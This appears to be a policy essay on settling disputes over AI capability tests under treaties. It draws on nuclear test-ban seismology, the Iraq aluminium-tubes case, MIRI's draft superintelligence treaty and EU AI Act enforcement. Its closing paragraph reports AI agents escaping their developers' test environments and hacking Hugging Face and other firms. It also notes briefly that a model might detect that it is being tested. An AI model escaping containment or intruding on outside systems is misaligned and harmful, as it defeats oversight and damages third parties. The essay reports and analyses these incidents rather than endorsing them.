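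The panel's choice was understandable, because people who have already assessed a hormone know a lot about it. The problem is worse in AI testing. Few people can test a leading model well, and many of them have worked for its developer, for a rival or for a government institute with an agreement to test its models. Excluding all of them might leave no one competent. A more practical rule would exclude anyone who has published a score for the disputed model, or who has worked for its developer in the last two years.

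States should also have to raise objections to a laboratory before it starts testing, and someone other than the laboratory should rule on them quickly, with no appeal. This would prevent a state from waiting for the result before raising a conflict of interest.

### Earthquakes, explosions and separate verdicts

The nuclear test-ban treaty leaves each state to judge for itself whether an event was a nuclear test. The treaty's technical body, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), runs monitoring stations around the world that detect shock waves and airborne radioactive particles. It shares the data and some analysis with member states, but it has no power to declare that a state has held a test.

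This is enough for large explosions. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, and nobody needed a tribunal to identify them. It works less well for small explosions, as an American accusation against China showed in 2026.

On 6 February Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a "yield-producing nuclear test" on 22 June 2020 (NPR, 2026). He said China had hidden it by decoupling, or setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations under the treaty. China's foreign ministry called the claims "outright lies", and a few days later its spokesman accused the United States of inventing a pretext to resume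 its own tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that American testing would resume.

The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, replied on the day of the speech that the network had recorded nothing resembling a nuclear test on the date in question (Floyd, 2026, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*). Many readers must have taken this as clearing China. On 17 February Floyd added that the stations had picked up two very small events, 12 seconds apart, on that earlier date. The network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far below that level, so the data alone could not show what had caused them.

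Both statements are accurate, but only the second shows how little a negative result meant. Decoupling in rock can make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller, according to a National Academies report that Liang cites, so a 300-tonne test could look like one of 8 to 15 tonnes. A secretariat that reports a low score for an AI model should likewise say how far the model could be over the threshold without its test detecting it.

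Other evidence did not settle the matter. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event from the area of China's test site. He saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion", according to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors earthquakes and explosions, agreed that the waves could fit an explosion. But it said that an earthquake can look the same when the evidence comes mainly from one good station, and that it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no sign of a test in satellite images, although a hidden test might well leave none.

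Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, lists the remaining possibilities: the event was too small for the network to detect, the CTBTO's data centre missed it, or it didn't happen. The centre might find very small explosions by comparing faint signals with records of earlier explosions at the same site, but governments would still decide what it had found.

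The accusation is plausible but unproved on the public evidence, though the United States may have better evidence that it hasn't published. An inspection might have helped, but the treaty permits inspections only after it enters into force, which requires ratification by nine more countries, including China and the United States. The accusation also came five and a half years after the event, by which time any short-lived radioactive traces would have decayed.

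Shared data still narrowed the disagreement. Nobody now disputes that the ground shook at 9:18 GMT or that the signal was tiny. A country without its own intelligence agency can read both Norway's analysis and America's.

Disputes under the Biological Weapons Convention have been hard to settle without such data. The treaty has no inspectors or monitoring network, only a right for members to call a meeting. In September 2022 Russia used that right to accuse the United States and Ukraine of running military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. The two governments answered that the laboratories worked on public health. The meeting ended without consensus, much as one had in 1997 after Cuba accused the United States of spreading a crop pest.

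Russia then asked the Security Council for an investigation. On 2 November 2022 only Russia and China voted for it, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained. UN officials said they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, but that the UN had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate. Russia had offered little evidence for its charge, so the other states had good reason to doubt it. But no one could clear Ukraine in a way that Russia would have had to accept.

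### Speed, skill and the great powers

| | Neutral expert | Judges | Each state for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 25 months for Baglihar, almost 11 years for Ratle | Nearly 4 years for each of the pulp mills, whaling and hormones cases | Immediate once the data are out, but with no end date |
| Expertise | High on measurement, weaker on what the treaty means | High on what the treaty means, borrowed on measurement | High in rich states, low in most others |
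| Great powers | Little tested; India walked out | Usually refuse, or accept only case by case | Easy to accept, because nothing binds them |
| Finality | Binding within the expert's remit, which the loser can dispute | Binding on the parties | None |

None of these is currently fast enough for AI. Four years ago, in early December 2022, ChatGPT had been public for less than a week. The invented retest could be much quicker than Baglihar, because the laboratories need days rather than months for each measurement and the treaty would already have fixed the method. Courts are slow for reasons that better technology won't change, such as rounds of written argument and long deliberation. A court could still rule first on whether to freeze a release, as the ICJ does with requests for emergency orders. In *Pulp Mills*, the ICJ took about ten weeks to refuse Argentina's request to stop construction,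 and one of the mills had been running for more than two years by the time of the judgment.

The hardest problem with using judges is getting great powers to accept their authority. Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council that accepts the ICJ's jurisdiction over disputes in general. The United States withdrew its acceptance in 1985, after Nicaragua sued it. China refused to take part in the arbitration the Philippines brought over the South China Sea, and it rejected the ruling in 2016. An AI treaty could require the United States and China to accept a court before any dispute arises, but they may refuse to sign for that reason. A neutral expert who decides only a narrow question, such as how many tasks a model completed, threatens them less because the expert doesn't rule on whether a state broke the law.

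A great power could agree right away to let each state reach its own verdict, and in the invented case this would have some practical effect. Once the secretariat published the count of 350 out of 620, each government could decide whether to allow the model to be sold in its country. If enough large markets refused it, the developer might add the safeguards without any finding. But small countries might be afraid to act on the count even if they believed it, and the accused state could keep citing its own institute's figure of 46%.

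## How politics enters technical findings, and what limits it

A government that keeps citing its own institute's figure may sincerely believe it. For most of the 1980s, the United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking a limit on nuclear tests, although many seismologists thought the American estimates were too high. In 2002 and 2003, the United States claimed that Iraq was buying parts for uranium centrifuges, but the inspectors who investigated disagreed. Later evidence contradicted the American government both times, so we can see where the technical work went wrong.

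### Measuring a bomb from another continent

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the limit had little scientific basis. The head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100, but the defense secretary insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored compliance with any of the three limits.

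An underground explosion sends out P waves, which squeeze and stretch rock much as sound does air. Seismologists measure the waves at many distant stations and average the results into a magnitude on a logarithmic scale. They then convert the magnitude into a yield with a formula fitted to explosions of known yield. In the 1970s the Americans used a formula fitted to their own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara.

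Nevada tests were a poor guide to explosions at the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs much of the seismic energy, while the old, cold rock under Kazakhstan transmits it well, so the same bomb produces a larger signal there. The Americans had seen this effect in 1965, when they exploded 80 kilotons under an Alaskan island and the Nevada formula gave an estimate of 300.

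Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give a formula for each site, where m is the magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons:

- Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y
- Semipalatinsk: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

Suppose a Soviet test registers magnitude 6.1. The Nevada formula gives log Y = (6.1 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.69, or a yield of about 490 kilotons, more than three times the limit. The Semipalatinsk formula gives log Y = (6.1 − 4.45) / 0.75 = 2.2, or about 160 kilotons.

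Even an estimate of 160 kilotons would not prove a violation. Another formula for Kazakhstan, which the National Academies cite, uses a coefficient of 0.77 instead of 0.75 and puts the same test at about 140 kilotons, below the limit.

### Half a correction

The United States could have fixed most of the problem by subtracting a suitable amount from every Soviet magnitude. When the limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests well above it. The Carter administration complained privately, and the Soviet government denied the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel unanimously agreed that a correction was needed but, according to van der Vink and Paine, recommended only about half of what the data suggested. The panel wanted to be fairly sure it would never underestimate a Soviet test.

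*Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) gives the adopted correction as 0.2 and the best estimate as about 0.45. The government kept its exact formula secret, but the published formulas show how much the choice of correction mattered.

| Method applied to a magnitude of 6.1 | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| Nevada formula, no correction | 490 kilotons |
| Nevada formula, correction of 0.2 | 280 kilotons |
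| Nevada formula, correction of 0.45 | 140 kilotons |
| Semipalatinsk formula | 160 kilotons |

A small correction makes sense for a military planner who would rather overestimate an enemy's bombs than underestimate them, but it is a bad basis for an accusation because it makes legal tests near the limit look like violations. From 1981 to 1990, American administrations repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

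In March 1984 the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that Carter had introduced the correction to seismic estimates of Soviet test yields to avoid confronting the Soviet Union, and that it made tests of around 300 kilotons look legal. The timing was convenient for Carter, but researchers had found years before he took office that hot rock under Nevada weakens the seismic waves used in those estimates. Seismologists could also check the correction against surface waves, which the hot rock barely weakens, and these too pointed to a larger correction. Even Lawrence Livermore, a weapons laboratory with little reason to support a test ban, found no evidence of cheating.

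Officials also misused the margin of error. They described the seismic estimates as accurate to a "factor of two", meaning that about 95 out of 100 measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300. A Pentagon official told senators that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons could have been 300, as if the Soviet Union could rely on such an underestimate. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), written for Congress, put the chance of a 300-kiloton test reading 150 or less at under 1 in 40, and the chance of two such tests both reading that low at about 1 in 1,600.

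The second figure is too reassuring because it is calculated as if the errors were independent. Much of the uncertainty came from the correction, and any error in it would have run in the same direction every time. The office recognised this risk and recommended calibrating the Soviet site with explosions of known yield.

It also compared Soviet tests with American ones, and the result weakened the accusation. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had best estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. The same methods gave best estimates above the limit for about as many American tests.

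The accusations continued. In June 1988 William Burns, the director of the arms control agency, told Congress that the United States could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt. He treated this uncertainty as evidence against the Soviet Union, saying it was "why we say that it is likely the Soviets are violating" the treaty.

### Two explosions in 1988

The treaty already provided for calibration. Once both countries ratified it, each would give the other the yields of two tests from every geologically distinct area. But the Senate would not approve the treaty, partly because senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests well enough. Without ratification, neither country had to share the data.

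In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's scientists measure a nuclear test on site. Each country exploded a bomb meant to yield between 100 and 150 kilotons. The scientists had lowered a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the speed at which the shock wave crushed the cable indicated the yield. For the Soviet test, the American team measured 115 kilotons and the Soviet team measured 122. *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* (Sykes, 1991) takes these figures from the *New York Times* because the official ones were still secret.

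According to the Semipalatinsk formula, a bomb of about 119 kilotons should register a magnitude of 6.0. Under the Nevada formula, the same magnitude would imply a yield of 380 kilotons, or about 210 with the correction of 0.2. This strongly supported the larger correction, though the evidence came from a single bomb. Soviet scientists then published the yields of some older tests, and Sykes found that they closely matched a formula he had derived without them.

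The Reagan administration had promoted the cable method as more accurate than seismology, but it put the American test in Nevada at 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the limit. TASS, the Soviet news agency, reported that distant Soviet stations had measured 140. The State Department said that the test had respected the limit, which was probably true, since the cable method could be off by 30%, but Washington had been less willing to excuse high readings from Soviet tests.

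In 1990 the administration of George H. W. Bush dropped the phrase "likely violation", and the Senate approved the treaty unanimously. The experiment was not the only reason, because the Cold War was also ending.

The accusers were wrong about large Soviet violations of the 150-kiloton test limit, but the seismic evidence could not show whether there had been small ones. Sykes's improved estimates put five tests between 1976 and mid-1988 above the limit, the largest at 170 kilotons. All five were consistent with the limit once he allowed for measurement error, but he could not rule out an excess of 10% or less. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to tolerate one or two slight, accidental breaches a year.

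### The aluminium tubes

In September 2002 American officials said Iraq had tried to buy thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes for gas centrifuges, spinning machines that enrich uranium. President George W. Bush and his senior officials presented the tubes as proof that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme, according to ISIS (2003), an American institute that studies nuclear weapons. Iraq said the tubes were for artillery rockets.

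In an American intelligence estimate that October, the CIA and most other agencies judged that the tubes were for centrifuges. The Energy Department, whose laboratories employed the government's centrifuge engineers, thought they probably were not, although it accepted on other grounds that Iraq was restarting its programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau rejected both claims. The public version of the estimate mentioned only that "some" specialists disagreed about the tubes, without identifying them.

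The IAEA could visit the factories. Its inspectors carried out 139 inspections at about 106 places in two months, focusing mainly on the tubes, according to UN News (2003). Their preliminary view on 8 January was that the tubes were "not directly suitable" for enrichment but "consistent" with ordinary rockets, the Washington Post (2003) reported. The tubes were narrow and thick-walled for a centrifuge, and their 81-millimetre diameter matched that of a rocket Iraq already made.

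American officials had asked why anyone would want such precisely made tubes for a cheap rocket. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) assembled centrifuge manufacturing experts from several countries and collected Iraqi design papers, committee minutes and samples. These showed why the engineers had kept tightening the specifications. On 7 March 2003, IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei told the Security Council that the agency had found no evidence that Iraq intended the tubes for anything but rockets. According to Democracy Now! (2003), Secretary of State Colin Powell told the council again that the tubes were for centrifuges after ElBaradei had rejected that claim.

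The inspections stopped on 17 March, less than four months after they had resumed (IAEA 2003). The invasion began three days later. The American-led Iraq Survey Group then searched the country and found no revived nuclear programme. It concluded in 2004 that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes. Its first leader, David Kay, was unlikely to be biased towards clearing Iraq, since he had told the BBC before the war that Iraq was "going for a large scale program".

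International inspectors have also been badly wrong. The IAEA missed a large secret enrichment programme in Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War, so American officials had some reason to distrust a reassuring report. But by March 2003 the agency had specific evidence about these tubes, and the officials had no good answer to it.

### Who writes the formula

Lynn Sykes, one of the American negotiators in 1974, recalls in the Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *Ear to the Ground, Listening for Nuclear Blasts* that "just two people" controlled nearly all the information on estimating Soviet yields from seismic readings. To him, both seemed determined to prevent a complete test ban.

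In an AI treaty, the equivalent of the formula is the annex that sets the test software, the number of attempts and the scoring rules. Few people can write such an annex, so two or three experts might end up controlling it. They could then decide cases through choices that look merely careful. Suppose both laboratories in the invented case record 300 successes on 620 tasks, or 48%, and the verdict is "not established". If the secretariat had decided to add 5 percentage points to every score, to allow for abilities its testers may have failed to draw out, the count would rise by 31 to 331, exactly the number needed for a finding.

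Like the Air Force's panel in 1977, the secretariat would have hidden a preference for one kind of error over another inside a measurement. The reported score should be the testers' best estimate. States that want to be more cautious should lower the threshold or widen the safety margin, where everyone can see the change.

### Who supplies the secret evidence

On the day ElBaradei reported on the tubes, he also told the Security Council that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. Governments had been repeating the story for months, but the agency had received the documents only in February.

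Governments often withhold evidence against other states to protect their sources. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue that governments share more with international bodies that can keep secrets. An AI secretariat would also need to keep secrets, because an accusing state's evidence might come from a classified cyber test whose tasks would reveal how its own hackers work.

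A confidential claim can still be false, so secret evidence, like a whistleblower's testimony, should be enough to justify testing a model but not to support a finding. Even under that rule, the states with the best intelligence would influence which models the secretariat examined, much as American claims about aluminum tubes set the inspectors' agenda in Iraq. Testing every major model at release would weaken that influence.

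### Who pays, appoints and lets the testers in

In April 2002 the United States campaigned to remove the OPCW's first Director-General, José Bustani. American officials accused him of mismanagement. Bustani said they objected to his efforts to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there. Member states dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, and in 2003 an international labour tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful. The United States pays about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget, but when it later tried to deny ElBaradei a third term there, it found too little support and he stayed.

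AI evaluators depend even more than nuclear inspectors on the organisations they test. A nuclear inspector has a treaty right to enter a declared plant, whereas CAISI tests American models under voluntary agreements and METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report on terms that let the company veto publication. An institute that embarrasses a developer may have to wait longer for access to the next model, and its staff can see that risk without being threatened. They may also hope to work for the developer one day, since leading AI companies pay engineers several times an inspector's salary.

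A conflict of interest can also arise when a developer pays for the test questions and has access to them. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch disclosed only after the announcement that OpenAI had paid for the problems and had access to most of them. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, and the score may have been sound, but outsiders had to trust the company that benefited from it.

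Governments can bias a test if their own agencies write its tasks. If the accused state's cyber agency writes a third of the agreed pool, the model's developer may get to see those tasks, while an agency of the accusing state can choose tasks that it already knows the model can do. The secretariat should therefore commission and pay for the tasks itself, and throw out any that one side's institute finds suspiciously easy.

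The treaty should also give the testers a right of access without needing an invitation, and fix each state's contribution for several years so that no government can cut it after an unwelcome result. The head of the secretariat could serve a single long term and be removed only for misconduct that a tribunal has confirmed. These rules would have protected Bustani, at least on paper, but they wouldn't stop a powerful state from refusing to pay. The bar on recent employees of the developer, suggested earlier for outside experts, should also cover the secretariat's staff.

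### How a report words its doubt

An IAEA report from early 2003, republished by ReliefWeb, states that by December 1998 there were "no key outstanding disarmament issues" in Iraq's nuclear file. The same sentence adds that "questions and concerns" remained, including the lack of evidence that Iraq had definitively abandoned its programme. Governments that supported or opposed the war could each quote the half that suited them. Both halves were accurate, but Iraq could never have fully resolved the concern about abandonment, because it is hard to document a decision not to do something.

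The agency had become more willing to describe such doubts after its failure before 1991. The anthropologist Anna Weichselbraun has written that its inspectors then had to turn from accountants into detectives. This helped them catch more, but it also required them to make more judgments, which an accused state can attack as biased.

AI testers could truthfully write "we cannot rule out that the model exceeds the threshold" about almost any capable model, and a hostile government could quote that sentence the way Burns used the uncertainty about Soviet tests. The testers' report should open with one of the three agreed verdicts, "crossed", "not crossed" or "not established", and then give the count and its margin of error. Suspicions should go in a separate section, each with the test that would confirm or dispel it.

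### Which remedies have worked

Joint calibration has the best evidence behind it. In 1988, two hostile governments measured the same explosion and got results within about 6% of each other. Before that, they had argued for more than a decade over estimates that differed by a factor of two or more.

For AI, both national institutes and the neutral laboratories could test a model that both states already have because its weights are public. Suppose each institute runs the same 200 tasks on it with the setup it used in the invented case. The accusing state's institute records 84 successes (42%), and the accused state's records 60 (30%). Nobody disputes what this model can do, so the same 12-point gap on the disputed model probably also comes from the test setups.

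Subtracting 12 points would not settle the matter, because the effect of a test setup changes with the model, while the rock under Kazakhstan stays the same from one bomb to the next. In the ARC-AGI-3 tests, the gap between the two setups more than doubled when GPT-6 Astra reasoned at low instead of maximum effort. Even in Kazakhstan, Sykes had to divide the main test area into three parts, because the differences between them could change an estimated yield by half. AI institutes would have to recalibrate for each new generation of models, preferably before anyone makes an accusation.

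Good evidence from medicine supports publishing methods before results. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at large trials funded by the US heart institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main measure, compared with 2 of 25 published later, when researchers had to register that measure in advance. Other things changed over those years, but the drop is hard to explain unless some of the earlier researchers had picked their measure after seeing the data. An institute testing AI models faces the same temptation if it can try several prompts, graders and time limits and then choose which results to report.

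Teams of mixed nationality have a less encouraging record. Barth recounts that when Soviet and American scientists discussed how to monitor a nuclear test ban in the late 1950s, they disagreed along national lines about instruments, theories and data. The IAEA's centrifuge experts also came from several countries, yet they reached a conclusion that held up. They worked for the agency, whereas the scientists of the 1950s were part of a negotiation between their governments. This suggests that who experts report to matters more than their nationality, though two cases are weak evidence.

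Recorded dissent has mainly helped people find out afterwards who was right. The Energy Department recorded its objection in the classified estimate before the Iraq war, but this did not stop the war. The objection might have had more effect if the public version had identified the dissenters as the government's own centrifuge specialists. The Douma leak was a good reason to print dissents beside the result, and an AI laboratory's report should also state each dissenter's expertise.

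Objections from outside the testing team deserve the same treatment. When the Office of Technology Assessment published its study, the Reagan administration told a House committee that the study was flawed. The committee asked for the technical evidence and received none, and its chairman said so in the published record. The accusations against the Soviet Union continued for another two years, but anyone who read the record could see how little evidence supported them.

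### The case for letting governments decide

Some people would say this gives experts too much power. If a government wrongly trusts a rival's promise, its citizens may suffer for the mistake, and they can vote out the government but not the secretariat. The Office of Technology Assessment itself called verification "political as well as technical", because people have to decide how much risk they will accept. Presidents Nixon and Ford considered accuracy within a factor of two sufficient because they thought a few undetected violations would bring little military advantage. Reagan considered it insufficient because he disagreed about what the Soviet Union might gain by cheating, a question seismologists could not settle.

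Experts have political views too. Sykes spent more than 50 years working to end nuclear testing, and when an interviewer asked whether there was a line between science and activism, he answered, "I think there isn't a line." Van der Vink had directed the study for Congress that he and Paine later defended. Paine worked for an environmental group that had set up seismic stations around the Soviet test site. Van der Vink and Paine's account of the dispute comes from one side and probably makes the other side look more cynical than it was.

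Their sympathies would be a serious problem if readers had to take their word for the yields, but they and their colleagues published their formulas. The cable measurements of 1988 supported those formulas. The government kept its own formula secret, so outsiders could not check it in the same way.

Governments should keep the decisions that depend on how much risk they will accept, such as where to set the threshold, how wide to make the safety margin and how to respond to a breach. They can set the threshold and margin before anyone tests the disputed model. In the invented case, if the laboratories record 300 successes out of 620, the accusing state may still decide that a model which can do nearly half of the tasks is too dangerous, and ban it at home. It may also ask the other members to lower the threshold for future models, but it should not be able to have the recorded result changed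 from 300 to 331.

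## Taking the invented case through AI treaty drafts and EU law

No existing AI treaty protects the recorded result in this way, but people have drafted some treaties. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out 15 articles and gives reasons for most of them. European law is further along, because the EU already has a regulator that can test a company's model and order it off the market.

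### A limit on training instead of ability

MIRI's draft treaty limits the number of calculations used to train a model, so it would not ban the model in the invented case for completing 58% of a pool of cyber tasks. It bans training runs of more than 10^24 calculations (a trillion trillion) and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 calculations.

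Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit ability directly. They limit the number of calculations instead because they want to stop dangerous models before they exist, and nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They also think that numerical caps prevent arguments over wording. Their example is the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, which is a poor fit because the United States and the Soviet Union argued for years over Soviet compliance.

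Still, inspectors can count calculations much more easily than they can measure abilities. They need to know how many chips a developer used, how fast the chips ran and for how long. Sixteen of Nvidia's common H100 AI chips would reach 10^22 calculations in about a week and 10^24 in about two years. To prevent developers from choosing a number format that makes the total look smaller, the draft would have inspectors count the actual operations or the equivalent in a standard format, whichever is higher.

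Under these rules, a dispute about what a model can do could start in two main ways. Article IV lets the draft's technical secretariat, the Coalition Technical Body, monitor approved training runs and order a pause if it sees "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". Article XIII lets it test finished models to decide whether the training limits need to change. Neither article lets it take a finished model off the market. "Worrisome" has no agreed meaning, so two laboratories could agree on a score and still disagree about whether it justifies a pause.

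The invented case therefore needs a small change to fit the draft. Suppose the accused state's company is still training the model, in an approved run of 5 × 10^23 calculations. The secretariat tests a saved copy, counts 350 successes on 620 tasks and orders a pause. The accused state replies that the score is no cause for worry.

### If the accused state sits on the Council

The draft's governing body, the Executive Council, starts with two members, the United States and China. Each can veto any decision the secretariat makes. If one is the accusing state and the other is the accused state, the accused state vetoes the pause and training continues.

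The accusing state can then lodge a complaint under Article XI. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself, half the time the chemical convention allows. If the accusing state isn't satisfied, it can ask the Council to adjudicate. The Council can have the secretariat collect documents and hold closed technical sessions. If it finds a violation, it can impose more monitoring, make the accused state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware.

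However, "all proactive Executive Council decisions require consensus", so a finding against a Council member needs that member's consent. The draft doesn't define "proactive", and the accusing state could argue that a finding isn't proactive because it responds to a complaint. This would not help much, because the draft has no other voting rule, and even a majority vote would need both members of a two-member Council. A challenge inspection also needs consensus, so the accused state could keep the inspectors out.

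When the OPCW's Executive Council votes on whether to stop a challenge inspection, neither the accuser nor the accused takes part. On a council of two, the same rule would leave nobody to vote. If only the accused state lost its vote, its accuser would decide alone. The two-member council could add members, but under the consensus rule each new member would also have a veto.

The accusing state would still have some leverage. A run above 10^22 calculations can't begin until American and Chinese inspectors on site both approve it in writing. Each country can therefore block the other's next run, even though it can't make the other pause the current one. If the accusing state refused every approval until the disputed run stopped, the accused state would probably start refusing approvals too. Much of the training in both countries would then stop without anyone having ruled on the 350 successes.

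The accusing state might also act alone. Article XII lets a state take Protective Actions without waiting for the Council to find a violation, if there is "credible evidence" of an attempt to build or deploy superintelligence in breach of the agreement. These actions are meant as a last resort, and outside emergencies a state should first try measures such as sanctions. The draft presumes such an attempt when development is both unauthorised and over the training limits, but the invented run is approved and under the limits. A score of 56% on cyber tasks would be weak evidence of a plan to build superintelligence.

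If the accusing state sabotaged the data centre anyway, the Council would review the sabotage afterwards, and this time the accusing state could veto a finding against itself.

### If the accused state has no seat

A smaller accused state would have no veto and might be left out of the Council's discussions, because the Council chooses which other states join them. If the United States and China agreed, the pause would stand. They could order an inspection, and the accused state would have to open the site within 24 hours. They could then find a violation and demand some of the state's chips. The accused state would have a say over who the inspectors were, but Article XI gives it no appeal against the finding.

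The same state may escape altogether if the two Council members disagree. If it is a close ally of one of them, that member can veto the pause, the inspection and the finding, however many successes are counted. An accusing state without a seat would need the support of both members. The 350 successes would therefore be enough to stop a run in a country that neither great power wanted to protect, but possibly not in any other country.

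### Why MIRI gave two countries a veto

Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement can work without the United States and China, which lead in AI, and that powerful states will join only if the terms suit their security and economic interests. They also want quick decisions, and fewer members mean fewer negotiations. They hope rulings within hours or days would persuade states to wait before taking Protective Actions. They expect the consensus rule to protect the limits from short-term pressure to relax them.

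Their best argument is that both countries would check compliance themselves anyway. The draft requires the secretariat to give both of them everything it collects, unfiltered. Older treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, such as the ban on intermediate-range missiles, also left verification to the two governments. Rivals may not need a third party to settle their disputes if each can count the other's missiles or chips.

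That argument is weaker for test scores. American officials and seismologists disagreed for years about the size of the same Soviet explosions, and an ability score depends on even more choices. The consensus rule also makes it just as hard to lower a limit that turns out to be too high.

The one exception is that the secretariat's head can change a training limit immediately if delay would pose a security risk. The change lasts 30 days unless the Council approves it for longer. In the invented case, the head could lower the ban threshold from 10^24 to 10^23 calculations, which would put the disputed run over the limit regardless of how anyone judged its cyber score. The draft seems to make the change binding even on a Council member for those 30 days, though the general veto makes this arguable.

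A head who did this to the United States or China would risk losing a second term. The Council appoints the head for four years and can renew the appointment once. Both members would have to agree to remove the head, but they would also have to agree to a renewal, so the offended country could block it. The single long term suggested earlier would end that threat.

### How the EU rules on a company's model

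The EU's AI Act places extra duties on the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models "with systemic risk". According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 51*, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides that the model has equivalent abilities or impact. The Act presumes such capabilities in any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, ten times the limit in MIRI's draft.

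If the company in the invented case sells its model in Europe, the European Commission's *Article 52* requires it to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model meets the first condition. The company can argue at the same time that this model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The burden of proof is on the company, and if its arguments are not "sufficiently substantiated", the model stays in the class.

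A company that says nothing may still come to the Commission's attention. The Commission has recruited 60 independent experts to a panel that advises on these models. Under *Article 90*, the panel can send the Commission an alert if it suspects that a model belongs in the class or poses a concrete risk. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) gives the voting rule as a simple majority of members, which would be 31 of the 60. The Commission doesn't have to act on an alert.

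Article 92 then lets the Commission's AI Office test the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. If the tests raise a serious concern, Article 93 lets the Commission require safeguards and have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, it gave the AI Office sole charge of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose models. The law did not change the procedure for contesting a classification.

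The detailed rules on testing are more useful to treaty drafters than the Act itself. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), testers can demand the model's weights, the machines it runs on and any access the company's employees have. They can also make the company stop logging what they do. This would make it much harder for a developer to identify the testers' requests and give them special treatment, though the model might still work out that it was being tested.

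The company gets several protections in return. The Commission has to consider an outside expert's contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months, and the company can object to an expert if it gives reasons. The company has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings before any fine. Outside lawyers and technical experts working for the company can usually read the Commission's evidence without redactions, but can't show it to the company. States could borrow this rule for test logs that would reveal secret tasks or hacking methods. A few named experts for the accused state could check the logs without their government keeping a copy.

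The company can also go to court. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* explains that the Court of Justice of the European Union can review every Commission decision under the Act. The court can cancel, lower or raise a fine. In a dispute over classification, the judges, like those in *Pulp Mills*, would have to review a technical judgment without being technical experts.

The Act has no rule for turning a score of 350 successes out of 620, or 300, into a verdict. The Commission's testers would have to explain why the score was high enough to worry about, and the company could challenge that explanation. If the company were using the test to contest a classification based on the amount of computation used in training, an inconclusive score of 300 would probably not be enough.

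### The first investigations, and what states could copy

These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Commission said beforehand that it would still try talks with companies about technical compliance first, and would use formal powers if talks fell short.

The first test of the powers concerns AI agents that escaped from their developers' test environments (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026), rather than a contested classification. The agents, built by OpenAI and Anthropic, had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and three other firms. By 6 December the Commission was assessing the two companies' replies to its questions and could open formal investigations that month, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

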